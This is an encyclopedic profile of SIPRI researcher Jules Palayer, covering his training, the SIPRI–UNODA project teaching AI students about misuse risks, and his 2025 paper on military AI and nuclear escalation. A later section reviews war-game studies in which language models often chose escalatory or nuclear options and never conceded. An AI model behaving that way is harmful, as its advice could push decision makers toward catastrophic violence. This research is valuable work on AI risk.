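# Jules Palayer: career and research at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute

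## Education, teaching at Leiden and his post at SIPRI

Jules Palayer researches artificial intelligence (AI) and international security at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute in Sweden that studies conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament. He belongs to its Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme, which works on how to govern the effects of AI on international peace and security. In September 2026, the EU Non-proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of European research institutes, listed him as a Researcher in its SIPRI staff list, *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute*.

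Much of his work concerns civilian AI, which is researched, developed or deployed for non-military purposes. Such AI matters to a peace institute because it is dual-use, meaning that people can also turn it to military or harmful ends. SIPRI has run a project on this problem with the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025), UNODA's log of the project, lists political disinformation, cyberattacks, terrorism and military operations among the possible misuses.

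The remedy Palayer studies is responsible innovation, in which researchers and companies identify the possible harms of their work early and act to reduce them. In its staff profile of the programme's director, *Dr Vincent Boulanin*, SIPRI calls this a form of "upstream" governance because it is supposed to work while a research group is still deciding what to build and what to publish. An export licence or an arms treaty usually takes hold later, once there is a product to sell or a weapon to use. Responsible innovation therefore depends on the people who do the technical work, and UNODA concedes that they can find it difficult to foresee the harm it might do.

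### Degrees and the Leiden post

Palayer trained in security studies. SIPRI's *Jules Palayer*, his staff profile, lists three degrees:

- a BA in International Security from the University of Barcelona
- an MA in Strategic Studies and International Security from the University of Granada
- an MA in Science and International Security from King's College London

SIPRI gives no years for his degrees. None is in computer science or engineering, although the London degree, judging by its title, came closest to technical subjects. His expertise, as SIPRI describes it, is in risk assessment, regulation and technology governance, so readers can expect policy arguments from his publications rather than new technical results. He works in English, French, Spanish and Catalan.

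Before joining SIPRI, Palayer was a Junior Lecturer in Security Studies at the Institute of Security and Global Affairs at Leiden University in the Netherlands. The profile does not give the dates of the post or the courses he taught. The experience is clearly relevant to his present job, since the project with UNODA is largely about teaching. It has run workshops for AI students and produced a handbook for their lecturers.

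### When he joined SIPRI

SIPRI's profile of him doesn't include a start date. He was there by 7–9 May 2025, when, according to SIPRI, he and Boulanin co-organized a panel and led a two-day workshop in New York on the misuse of civilian AI. SIPRI described him as a Researcher in the programme in July 2025, and he had the same title in September 2026.

The present evidence does not support a much earlier arrival date for Palayer. SIPRI states that the November 2025 report on civilian AI, by Palayer, Boulanin and Charles Ovink of UNODA, builds on activities "the authors organized between 2022 and 2025". Boulanin has worked at SIPRI since 2014, so this can be true of the group even if Palayer was not on the staff in 2022. UNODA dates the project's launch to 2023. It names nobody from SIPRI in its reports on the 2024 student workshops in Tallinn and Lisbon, and it names only Boulanin for the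 institute in its account of a panel at the UN that October.

This omission proves little, since short event reports rarely name everyone who did the work. SIPRI's list of its AI publications goes back to May 2019, and his name first appears there in June 2025, on a paper about military AI and nuclear escalation. Research papers take months to write and edit, so he had probably been at the institute for some time before the New York events.

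### The institute and the programme

SIPRI was founded in 1966. It works from open sources, which anyone can obtain, and is best known for its figures on arms transfers, military spending, the arms industry and nuclear forces. Karim Haggag became its director in September 2025. SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) reports operating income of 112.6 million Swedish kronor for 2025. About a quarter of this (28.4 million) came from a core grant from parliament, and 70 per cent (78.9 million) came from funding for external projects.

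Those proportions matter for Palayer because his work on civilian AI has relied on project funding from the European Union. The November 2025 report carries a notice that the views in it are the authors' own and do not represent those of SIPRI, UNODA or the EU (SIPRI 2025).

SIPRI organises its research by subject as well as by team. Emerging military and security technologies is a subject area within the larger field of armament and disarmament. According to SIPRI's *Emerging military and security technologies*, researchers in this area follow scientific developments, study how they could undermine or enhance peace, and look for existing or new rules to deal with them. Their research initiatives include AI, autonomy in weapon systems, quantum technologies, cybersecurity and international humanitarian law, the body of law that limits how parties may fight a war. The Governance of AI Programme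 is a team that works on several of these subjects. Sibylle Bauer, SIPRI's Director of Studies for armament and disarmament, oversees the work on emerging technologies.

Boulanin, who directs the programme, holds a doctorate in political science from Paris and has written widely on autonomous weapons. He has briefed the UN Security Council on emerging technologies and co-leads the EU-funded project on responsible innovation. He is also Palayer's most frequent co-author. All four of Palayer's publications from 2025 and 2026 are joint works, and Boulanin co-wrote three of them.

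Most of the programme's other output is about the military use of AI. Laura Bruun studies how autonomous weapons and military AI affect compliance with humanitarian law. Alexander Blanchard, a senior researcher, works on the control of autonomy in weapons and on how organizations govern their own use of AI. In June 2025 Bruun and Blanchard published a comparison of autonomous weapons with decision-support systems, which organize information, predict events or recommend actions to a human decision maker. Netta Goussac has written with Blanchard about policy on autonomous weapons and with Boulanin about how armed forces should buy AI.

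The team's report on bias in military AI followed a two-day expert workshop that SIPRI held in February 2025, with participants from governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the companies Palantir and OpenAI. Bruun and Marta Bo published the report that August, and SIPRI launched it at an online event. Palayer's work on civilian AI has also moved from meetings with practitioners to a published text.

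The same division of subjects holds for public appearances. SIPRI reported that Boulanin and Blanchard were the two members of the programme who shared their recent work at an international summit on responsible military AI, hosted by Spain in February 2026. Palayer spoke about the risks of civilian technology in July 2025 at AI for Good, a UN summit on the uses of AI for global problems.

The division has exceptions. Palayer's June 2025 paper is about military AI, and he wrote it with Vladislav Chernavskikh, who works in a different SIPRI team, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme. The institute's interest in responsible innovation also predates Palayer. Boulanin, Kolja Brockmann and a third author published a SIPRI report on responsible AI research and innovation in November 2020, four and a half years before Palayer's name first appears in the publication list.

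### The Yearbook chapter with Bruun and Boulanin

In the SIPRI report of November 2025, Palayer and his co-authors thank Bruun and Blanchard, among other colleagues, for their support. Palayer later wrote the chapter on AI in the SIPRI Yearbook 2026, the institute's annual assessment of armaments, disarmament and international security, with Bruun and Boulanin. SIPRI (2026) launched the yearbook at the Swedish parliament on 9 June 2026 and made the AI chapter one of its downloadable samples.

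The chapter has one part on military AI and another on civilian AI. SIPRI's web summary, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, credits the three authors with the whole chapter and does not assign parts to individuals. The discussion of autonomous weapons is in Bruun's field and cites earlier SIPRI reports that Bruun wrote or co-wrote, while the discussion of civilian AI is closer to Palayer's subject. The authors plausibly divided the drafting along those lines, but this is only a guess.

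In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) review what governments did about AI and security during 2025. They find that the number of forums and initiatives grew, but many discussions remained exploratory. Diplomats were still agreeing on terms and listing concerns, and had made less progress on concrete measures.

Their account of autonomous weapons shows why agreeing on terms takes so long. Once a person has activated them, these weapons can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. A group of governmental experts in Geneva has led the work since 2017. Its current task, due for completion in 2026, is to draft by consensus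 the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding beforehand whether it would be legally binding.

In 2025 the group met for ten days, and much of the argument was about what counts as such a weapon. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description. Most states wanted to delete it, arguing that killing is an effect of how someone uses a weapon, not a property of the weapon. They feared that the word would exempt systems that injure people or destroy objects. As a compromise, the ICRC suggested clarifying that a system does not fall outside the description merely because it has no lethal effect. Israel and the United States gave this idea initial support.

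States also disagreed over the verb "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, because looser wording might also cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra verb could narrow the group's work too far. Bruun and colleagues attribute these disputes to states' vested interests in how many of the world's weapons a future agreement would cover, rather than to technical differences.

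The harder legal issue is how much a human must do. In 2025 support grew for the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had put into the draft. Most states accepted that the necessary degree of control depends on the circumstances, but they disagreed about the phrase's legal standing. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that humanitarian law already implicitly requires such control, whereas the United States regarded the phrase as useful guidance and not as an existing duty. A new agreement would spell out obligations that states already have if the first view is correct, but would create those obligations if the second is.

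By September 2025, 42 parties to the convention had said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the draft. Others thought existing law was sufficient. The group works by consensus, so a few objectors can hold up the rest. Some states have therefore looked to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. The Assembly held two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. Delegates there could also discuss matters that the Geneva talks mostly leave aside, such as police use of these weapons and their spread to armed groups. Most states still preferred Geneva. Bruun and colleagues point out that supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the UN, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

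Since 2023 governments have also paid more attention to other military uses of AI, including targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. According to SIPRI's summary, reports of such uses in Gaza and Ukraine drew particular attention to decision-support systems in 2025. Software that only advises a commander falls outside the usual description of an autonomous weapon, a distinction that is important for Palayer's paper on nuclear escalation.

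The chapter covers more new institutions for civilian AI. In 2025, UN member states agreed to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Other developments that year included a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to participants beyond governments, and a summit in Paris. Meanwhile, the European Union, China and the United States were moving from the founding laws and voluntary principles of 2023–24 to detailed, enforceable rules. These rules bind companies and public bodies but do not specify what individual researchers or students should know about the misuse of their work. SIPRI and UNODA set out to fill that gap with their joint project.

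## Teaching AI students about security risks, 2023 to July 2025

The Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, approved funding for SIPRI and UNODA's joint project on 18 November 2022. Its *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022) allots about €1.78 million for 36 months of work. UNODA was responsible for carrying out the project, with support from SIPRI, which is probably why the UN published the project's handbook rather than SIPRI.

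The project aimed to involve the civilian AI community in reducing the risk that "irresponsible actors" would divert and misuse the community's research. The Council barred it from establishing new standards, principles or regulation, and from entering areas that belong to the member states. SIPRI and UNODA could teach, publish and bring people together, but could not impose requirements on companies or laboratories.

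### Why the project addressed civilians

The Council of the European Union's project plan, *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022), gives the reasons for working with civilians. According to the plan, autonomous weapons were already a major concern in arms control, but existing diplomacy might not be enough to stop someone repurposing civilian research. Its example from robotics is the Islamic State group, which armed recreational drones and used them in Syria.

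According to the plan, AI is harder to control. Algorithms and data change quickly, and they are intangible, so customs officers cannot inspect them like physical goods. Private companies lead the research and want to protect their proprietary algorithms. The expertise and materials for repurposing AI are available worldwide.

If border controls can do little, the people who build the technology become more important. The plan describes them as often unaware of the danger or hesitant to join arms control discussions. It calls students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) central to the effort because they are still in education. Training armed forces would not have met this need, because a defence ministry can review a weapon before buying it but usually has no control over a model that a university research group posts online.

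The plan consisted of teaching materials, workshops for students and educators, and meetings with industry. The materials were to include a handbook, about ten podcasts and a blog series. An advisory board of outside AI experts, most of them professors, gave guidance but had no decision-making power.

### The student workshops

The first workshop took place in Malmö, Sweden, on 16–17 November 2023. SIPRI (2023) counted 24 participants from 17 countries. Professors from Malmö University and Umeå University also took part. The second workshop, in Tallinn in February 2024, had 18 students from 13 countries, including China, Egypt, India, Iran and Türkiye. The third, in Lisbon that June, had 18 participants from 11 countries, eight women and ten men.

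Each workshop lasted two days and covered similar material. Students learned how peaceful research can create security risks, how they might prevent or reduce those risks, and how to encourage responsible practice in others. SIPRI (2024) reports that the Tallinn workshop used seminars, live polls and scenario-based exercises. UNODA adds that students in Tallinn and Lisbon did red-teaming and blue-teaming, in which a red team usually looks for ways to misuse or attack a technology and a blue team tries to defend it. Students also carried out their own risk assessments.

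UNODA's call for the fourth workshop, planned for Brussels in November 2024, required applicants to be master's or PhD students in AI, robotics or a related technical field. They needed no knowledge of AI ethics or international security and had no work to do outside the workshop. The project paid for travel and accommodation, and those who completed the course received a UN certificate. The organizers selected participants for their motivation and for a mix of regions, genders, disciplines and career plans.

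The original plan was to organize each regional workshop with one university in the EU and one elsewhere. SIPRI and UNODA name only European partner universities for the first three workshops, and the students from other regions travelled to Europe.

The project also worked with teachers. SIPRI and UNODA held a roundtable in Lisbon on including responsible innovation in AI courses (SIPRI, 2024). They held another in Brussels, which FARI's *Responsible Innovation and the education of future AI practitioners* (2024) describes as a chance for professors and curriculum developers to compare good practices and find gaps. The first day of the New York workshop in May 2025 was about adding material on dual-use risks to STEM curricula, and on the second day the participants met UN officials and diplomats.

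Palayer's name appears only in accounts of the later events:

| Event | Date | Attendance | SIPRI staff named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malmö student workshop | November 2023 | 24 | None ("SIPRI experts") |
| Tallinn student workshop | February 2024 | 18 | None |
| Lisbon student workshop | June 2024 | 18 | None |
| Panel at the UN, New York | October 2024 | More than 60 | Boulanin |
| Brussels educators' roundtable | November 2024 | Not given | None |
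| New York panel and workshop | May 2025 | Not given | Boulanin and Palayer |
| AI for Good talk, Geneva | July 2025 | More than 200 | Palayer |

There is therefore no public evidence that Palayer taught at any of the three student workshops, though he may have, and the staff lists do not settle the question. SIPRI's *Responsible innovation in AI for peace and security* lists him as one of four researchers on the project, alongside Boulanin, Blanchard and Brockmann, but does not say when each joined. The personnel list in UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security* has only Boulanin and Charles Ovink, but it is clearly incomplete, since UNODA credits Palayer as an author of the handbook.

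### The handbook with Boulanin and Ovink

Ovink is a political affairs officer at UNODA who specializes in responsible innovation and disarmament education. He had led similar work with universities in New York, Tokyo, Singapore and elsewhere, and he moderated the UN panel of October 2024. In 2025, Palayer worked with him on the handbook, the Geneva talk and the project's final report.

UNODA published the *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer, 2025) as number 45 in its Occasional Papers series, dated 31 July 2025. It is meant for lecturers who want to add the subject to their courses, and for students and practitioners reading on their own. It aims to give them the basic knowledge and means to understand, evaluate and mitigate the risk of misuse while research is still under way. It pays particular attention to decisions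 about how to develop a technology and how to spread it, because both affect how easily someone else can misuse it.

The 2022 plan called for a handbook that would explain these decisions, introduce the relevant international law and export controls, and provide practical tools such as risk-assessment templates. The practical part of UNODA's *Responsible innovation for peace and security* (2025), subtitled "a how-to guide", is a 21-page chapter that starts on page 43.

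Lecturers can also use a set of model slides from the project, UNODA's *Responsible AI for Peace and Security* (2025). The slides list no authors, so they are evidence of what the project taught, not of what Palayer wrote. They divide the subject into three sessions, on risks, governance and practice.

In the first session, students spend 15 minutes in groups of four or five finding examples of how AI could undermine peace and security, then present them to the class. The lecturer introduces the formula risk = likelihood × impact and distinguishes three types of risk: accidental risk, where the intended use goes wrong; misuse; and structural risk, where a technology disrupts its wider environment.

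The formula is easy to teach but hard to apply to misuse. A 1 per cent chance of harming 1,000 people gets the same score as a 50 per cent chance of harming 20, although a government might treat the two very differently. The likelihood of misuse also depends on the plans of people the student has never met.

The second session covers laws, voluntary rules and self-regulation. Lecturers will need to update it because one of its examples is a 2023 US executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

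The main exercise, in the third session, has three steps. The slides leave the choice of technology open. Suppose a student has written software that lets a small drone navigate by camera when satellite signals fail, and wants to publish the code.

The first step is to map the risk by asking what could go wrong. One method on the slides, a fault tree, starts from a harmful event and works back to its causes. Here the event might be an armed group flying explosives into a building despite the jamming of satellite signals. The group would need a drone, explosives and a way to navigate without those signals, and the code would supply the navigation. The student would also note the risk of an accidental crash. Some of the danger comes from the software's design, and some from the decision to release it ready to fly.

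**The second step is to decide whether the risk is tolerable.** The options are to accept the risk, mitigate it, avoid it by stopping development, or transfer it to someone else. The slides describe acceptance as unlikely when peace and security are at stake. Stopping may be excessive in this case, because the same software could help a rescue team.

In the third step, the student chooses what to do. A technical fix might restrict the software to areas that the operator has already mapped. A "diffusion fix" changes how the work spreads. For example, the student could publish the method and test results but share the working code only with researchers whose identity the university has checked. If neither is enough, the student can take the problem to colleagues or escalate it to the university or the government.

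The exercise turns a vague worry into decisions a student can make, but students don't learn from it how well any of those decisions would work. Anyone with the source code could remove the restriction on mapped areas. Withholding the code would be harder to get around, but would also make it harder for other scientists to check the results.

### The Geneva talk

Palayer presented the case for this kind of teaching at the AI for Good summit in Geneva on 8 July 2025. He spoke with Ovink and Vivianne Manlai, a fellow of the Talos Network and former intern in SIPRI's AI programme. SIPRI says that Palayer talked about the risks of civilian AI and the need to identify and mitigate them early in a system's life. According to UNODA, the main argument was that change has to start with the education of AI practitioners.

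This applies the "upstream" idea behind responsible innovation to teaching. Practitioners are present when a team chooses its data, its design and how to release its work, and some of those choices are hard to reverse. For example, a research group cannot recall every copy of its code after publishing it.

Most of this is convincing, but its weak point is assuming that people who understand a risk can also act on it.

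### What a trained engineer can change

An engineer in a large company usually has less influence than a PhD student, who often has a real say in what to publish and in what form. Engineers can propose a safeguard, write down a possible misuse or ask for more tests before release, which is sometimes enough, especially if the safeguard is cheap. But they cannot normally delay a product on their own, and a manager worried about a competitor may overrule them. The project's slides partly reflect this, since they state that responsible innovation should involve decision makers as well as designers. However, the student workshops could only reach people who were years away from making such decisions.

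Speakers at the project's UN panel in October 2024 did not consider education sufficient. Kerstin Vignard of Johns Hopkins University wanted robust regulatory standards to guide AI development. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, a member of the project's advisory board, said policymakers as well as developers were responsible for AI education. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum industry body, said companies were prepared to adopt responsible practices. If he is right, trained employees will find managers who listen to them. But if companies adopt such practices only when this requires little sacrifice, employees will need a law or professional standard to point to, and the Council had told the project not to create either.

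"Start with education" is therefore reasonable advice, as long as no one thinks education can replace regulation. The organizers seem to have understood that training students was not enough, since they also planned roundtables with industry and a discussion of how to support students after they entered the workforce. Ovink also continued to meet practitioners after the handbook came out. According to UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly* (2025), he spoke at a robotics conference in Seoul in September 2025, in a session hosted by Google DeepMind and Seoul National University.

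There is no public evidence that the workshops changed what participants later did. The 2022 plan included surveys before and after the activities to show their short- and long-term value. UNODA's log and SIPRI's reports on the three student workshops contain no survey results, and no published evaluation of the project is known. SIPRI and UNODA had to send the EU quarterly joint reports as the basis for the Council's evaluation, so some findings may be unpublished.

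A survey at the end of a two-day course can show that students know more than when they arrived, but it can't answer the main question, which is whether they will act differently at work two years later. The organizers also chose people partly for their motivation, so many participants may already have been inclined to take the subject seriously. A better test would be to contact participants after a few years, along with applicants who did not get a place, and ask both groups whether they had ever assessed a project for misuse or changed a release because of that risk.

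The three workshops reached 60 people in total, so any wider effect depends on lecturers using the handbook in their own courses. When SIPRI and UNODA announced the handbook, neither said how many universities had agreed to use it.

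## The June 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear escalation

In June 2025, a month before the handbook came out, SIPRI published *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, which Palayer wrote with Vladislav Chernavskikh of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme. The paper examines whether AI can make nuclear war more likely even when armed forces keep it out of their nuclear weapon systems. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funded it.

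Chernavskikh is the first author and had already written about nuclear weapons and AI for SIPRI in 2024. By early December 2026, the paper's web page said that Palayer "was" a Researcher in the AI programme but used the present tense for Chernavskikh's post. This suggests that Palayer has left, but SIPRI gives no date, and the EU consortium still listed him in September 2026.

Government promises about AI and nuclear weapons mostly concern the launch decision. When the paper came out, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had said that humans would keep control of that decision. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, count seven, all except Israel and North Korea. But a government can keep this promise while its generals rely on software to assess what an enemy is doing in the days before a launch decision.

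### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

Nuclear escalation is the growth of a conventional conflict until someone uses nuclear weapons. The paper distinguishes three kinds:

- **Deliberate:** a state means to escalate, for example to stop an offensive that its conventional forces cannot hold.
- **Inadvertent:** a state does not expect its action to cause escalation, but the action crosses a rival's threshold.
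- **Accidental:** someone makes a mistake or acts without authority.

Strategic stability exists when no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. It depends largely on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, neither gains much by striking first. But a state that expects to lose its weapons at the start of a war has a reason to strike first.

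Chernavskikh and Palayer worry about AI in non-nuclear military systems because of entanglement, the sharing of satellites, launchers or command systems between conventional and nuclear forces. For example, the US uses its early-warning satellites to watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads.

The paper's example is an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The paper describes it in one sentence, so the details here are illustrative. Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war, and one wants to blind the other's missile defences before an air raid. AI helps its hackers find a flaw in the satellite network that supplies data to those defences. The attack works, and the victim can no longer detect incoming missiles, whether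 conventional or nuclear. The victim does not know what the attacker intended, and a nuclear first strike might begin the same way. It may put its nuclear forces on alert, or use them while it still can. Either escalation would be inadvertent, because the attacker wanted neither.

Hackers could attempt all of this without AI, but AI improves their chance of success and may lead both sides to believe that such attacks will succeed. The paper leaves open whether AI creates new risks, worsens old ones or changes the nature of escalation. This example best fits the second possibility.

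### Decision-support systems

The paper divides decision-support systems into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive types. Even a descriptive system, which only organizes data, can push a commander towards escalation, because its layout and wording affect how people interpret a situation.

The danger builds up in stages. The system takes in data from sensors, databases and public sources. Some of its output is wrong, partly because machine-learning models can fail in situations unlike their training data. The officer reading the output often cannot see how the model reached it, and may accept it anyway, a tendency called automation bias. The error then moves up the chain of command, where it may look like any other intelligence. Faster operations leave less time to catch it at each stage.

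Deterrence also requires leaders to judge what an adversary intends, and Chernavskikh and Palayer consider AI poorly suited to this. A model can predict where a ballistic missile will land because physics governs its flight, but it has much less basis for inferring a government's resolve from its actions. They recall Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 chose not to report an apparent US missile attack that turned out to be a false alarm. They argue that AI, at least for now, cannot exercise that kind of doubt.

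The argument about speed is weaker. In a later SIPRI report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note that AI could detect an attack sooner and so give leaders more time to respond. The effect depends largely on whether a government uses that time to check the warning or expects its commanders to act sooner.

### Autonomy and retaliatory forces

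AI also lets weapons and sensors work with less human direction. This affects nuclear risk when they have counterforce potential, meaning they can target an adversary's military forces, including its nuclear ones. For example, better target recognition could help an attacker find mobile missile launchers. The state that owns the launchers then has reason to doubt that enough would survive to retaliate, and may fire early in a crisis. The attacker, more confident in its conventional weapons, may be more willing to use them against nuclear targets. Even in peacetime, the fear of being unable to retaliate can lead a state to build more warheads or widen the conditions for using them.

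Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 puts more emphasis on "aerospace attacks" as grounds for nuclear use, and explicitly includes drones. Yet Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons, so damage to nuclear forces does not automatically cause escalation.

Chernavskikh and Palayer also concede that even with AI, an attacker would need powerful forces to disarm a major nuclear power, because it would have to destroy submarines, silo fields and several airbases. They expect key parts of the retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to survive in the near term. India, North Korea and Pakistan are more exposed because their arsenals are smaller and less varied.

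This considerably limits the argument's scope, because autonomy threatens the largest arsenals least. The main remaining danger for the states that own them is that a government may wrongly believe its forces are vulnerable and act on that belief. China falls between these states and those with more vulnerable arsenals. According to the paper, concern about advanced US conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

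### Who can launch, and how fast

The harm from a bad recommendation depends partly on how quickly a state can act on it. Russia and the United States, unlike France, keep some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes, before incoming warheads land, a posture called launch on warning. China and India have no-first-use policies, under which they would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. They typically store warheads apart from launchers in peacetime, so preparing a launch takes longer, leaving more time to discover a mistake.

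That contrast may be weakening. Su and colleagues report US claims that China may be moving towards launch on warning, and some analysts argue that India is building the same capability. The distance between states also affects how long they have to respond. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near the country's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30–45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That seems too little time for human review to achieve much.

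The risk also depends on who may order a launch. In France, Russia and the United States the national leader decides alone, so software would only have to mislead one person. China may require a collective decision. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest several layers of human authorization as a safeguard. More people could then object, but this would help less if they all relied on the same system.

### Do language models escalate more than people?

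As evidence that AI advice could be dangerous, the paper says that a 2024 study of fictional nuclear scenarios found that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, often chose more escalatory options than human participants did. It cites *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, but that study had no human participants.

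Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and ran each combination ten times. In each simulation, eight copies of one model played eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored a de-escalating action at −2 points and a nuclear one at 60.

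In the scenario with no incident, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. None of the five models showed statistically significant de-escalation in any scenario. Nuclear actions were rare. They made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's choices in the scenario with no incident, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 chose none. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, chose them about 7 per cent of the time.

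The only mention of people in the source cited by SIPRI's paper is a remark, based on other research, that humans in similar war games tend to be more cautious. SIPRI's paper therefore misreports the source, and it cites nothing else for the comparison.

The June 2025 paper's sentence may refer to *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which did compare models with people. In that study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a fictional US–China crisis near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10, and GPT-4o on 9. The models could be more aggressive, but they were also more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. The game had no nuclear options, so it would not have supported the June 2025 paper's sentence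 either.

These models are now long out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

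GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This is at most partial support for SIPRI's worry about time pressure, because Payne's deadline marked the point at which a losing side would lose for good and did not give the model less time to think.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on a board game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory over an opponent that could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every scenario and language. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese.

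Jensen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 and found far more restraint. They collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on four areas of nuclear policy. In the benchmark's 76 crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers, though they threatened to do so in 8 to 22 per cent. The gap is most likely due to the design of the tests. In Touchent's game, a launch guarantees a win and the prompt never mentions civilians, while the benchmark's scenarios have no winning or correct answer.

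The models also answered the benchmark's questions inconsistently. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, the model picked a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. This supports the paper's general warning about unreliable advice more strongly than it supports the claim that models are more aggressive than people.

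*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four non-nuclear crises. Gemini 3, the closest match, made the same choice as the students 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 33 per cent in the second. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions as the crises went on.

| Experiment | Human players | Nuclear options |
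|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | None | Yes |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 experts | No |
| Payne | None | Yes |
| Solopova and colleagues | Students | No |
| Touchent | None | Yes |
| Jensen and colleagues | None | Yes |

None of the six can show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons. A direct test would put both through the same simulated nuclear crisis. Giving some of the people a model's advice would make the test more useful, because the paper is mainly about leaders who take advice from software, not software that launches missiles.

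### Proposals and the October 2025 report

Chernavskikh and Palayer want more research before anyone writes rules. They propose working through specific crisis scenarios to see where AI might cause escalation, then using the results to develop training standards for operators of military AI. Operators would learn to challenge the AI's recommendations and check them against other sources and systems. The scenarios could also help governments design military hotlines and systems for notifying each other of their activities.

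Training can help operators deal with bad advice, but it cannot reassure a rival that its missile launchers are safe. Hotlines might do more to provide that reassurance. In the satellite example, the attacker could call to say that it was targeting only the missile defences, but this would work only if the victim believed it in the middle of a war.

SIPRI returned to the subject in October 2025 with the report by Fei Su, Wilfred Wan, Lora Saalman and Chernavskikh, which the German Federal Foreign Office funded. Palayer is not an author, but Su and colleagues thank him, Boulanin and others for feedback on earlier drafts. They cite the June paper when discussing cyber operations and counterforce. They also cite the study by Rivera and colleagues as evidence that language models could contribute to escalation, but do not compare the models with humans.

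They propose that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilizing and take steps to ensure that drones never carry nuclear weapons. They also suggest that these states could agree on rules of conduct for AI-enabled forces, modeled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.

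## The November 2025 report on the dangers of civilian AI

Five months after the paper on nuclear escalation, SIPRI published a longer work by Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025). *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* maps the dangers of civilian AI and argues that responsible innovation could reduce most of them. The three present the findings as a shared view and do not assign chapters to individuals, so none of the arguments can be attributed to Palayer alone.

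Two sets of talks had given little attention to the weaponization of civilian AI. Diplomats working on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, largely left it out because military questions were beyond the agreement's scope. Those negotiating on autonomous weapons looked almost entirely at systems built for armed forces.

### Who the authors consulted

The authors combined desk research with what they heard at events between 2022 and 2025. They thank more than 200 experts and list the events:

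- seven dialogues on particular themes, with participants from several sectors
- six closed-door roundtables with companies
- five workshops for graduate students
- four roundtables with professors of technical subjects
- two public panel discussions

The report draws on a wide range of contacts, but readers cannot check most of what they said. Company representatives spoke under the Chatham House rule, which forbids attributing remarks to a speaker. The report names six of the companies: Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Anthropic and Boston Dynamics. These companies said they had detected or quickly stopped many forms of misuse, which is their assessment of their own work.

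### Misuse, accidents and shifts of power

Boulanin and colleagues sort risks mainly by how the harm comes about, dividing them into misuse, accidental and structural risks, as the project's teaching slides do.

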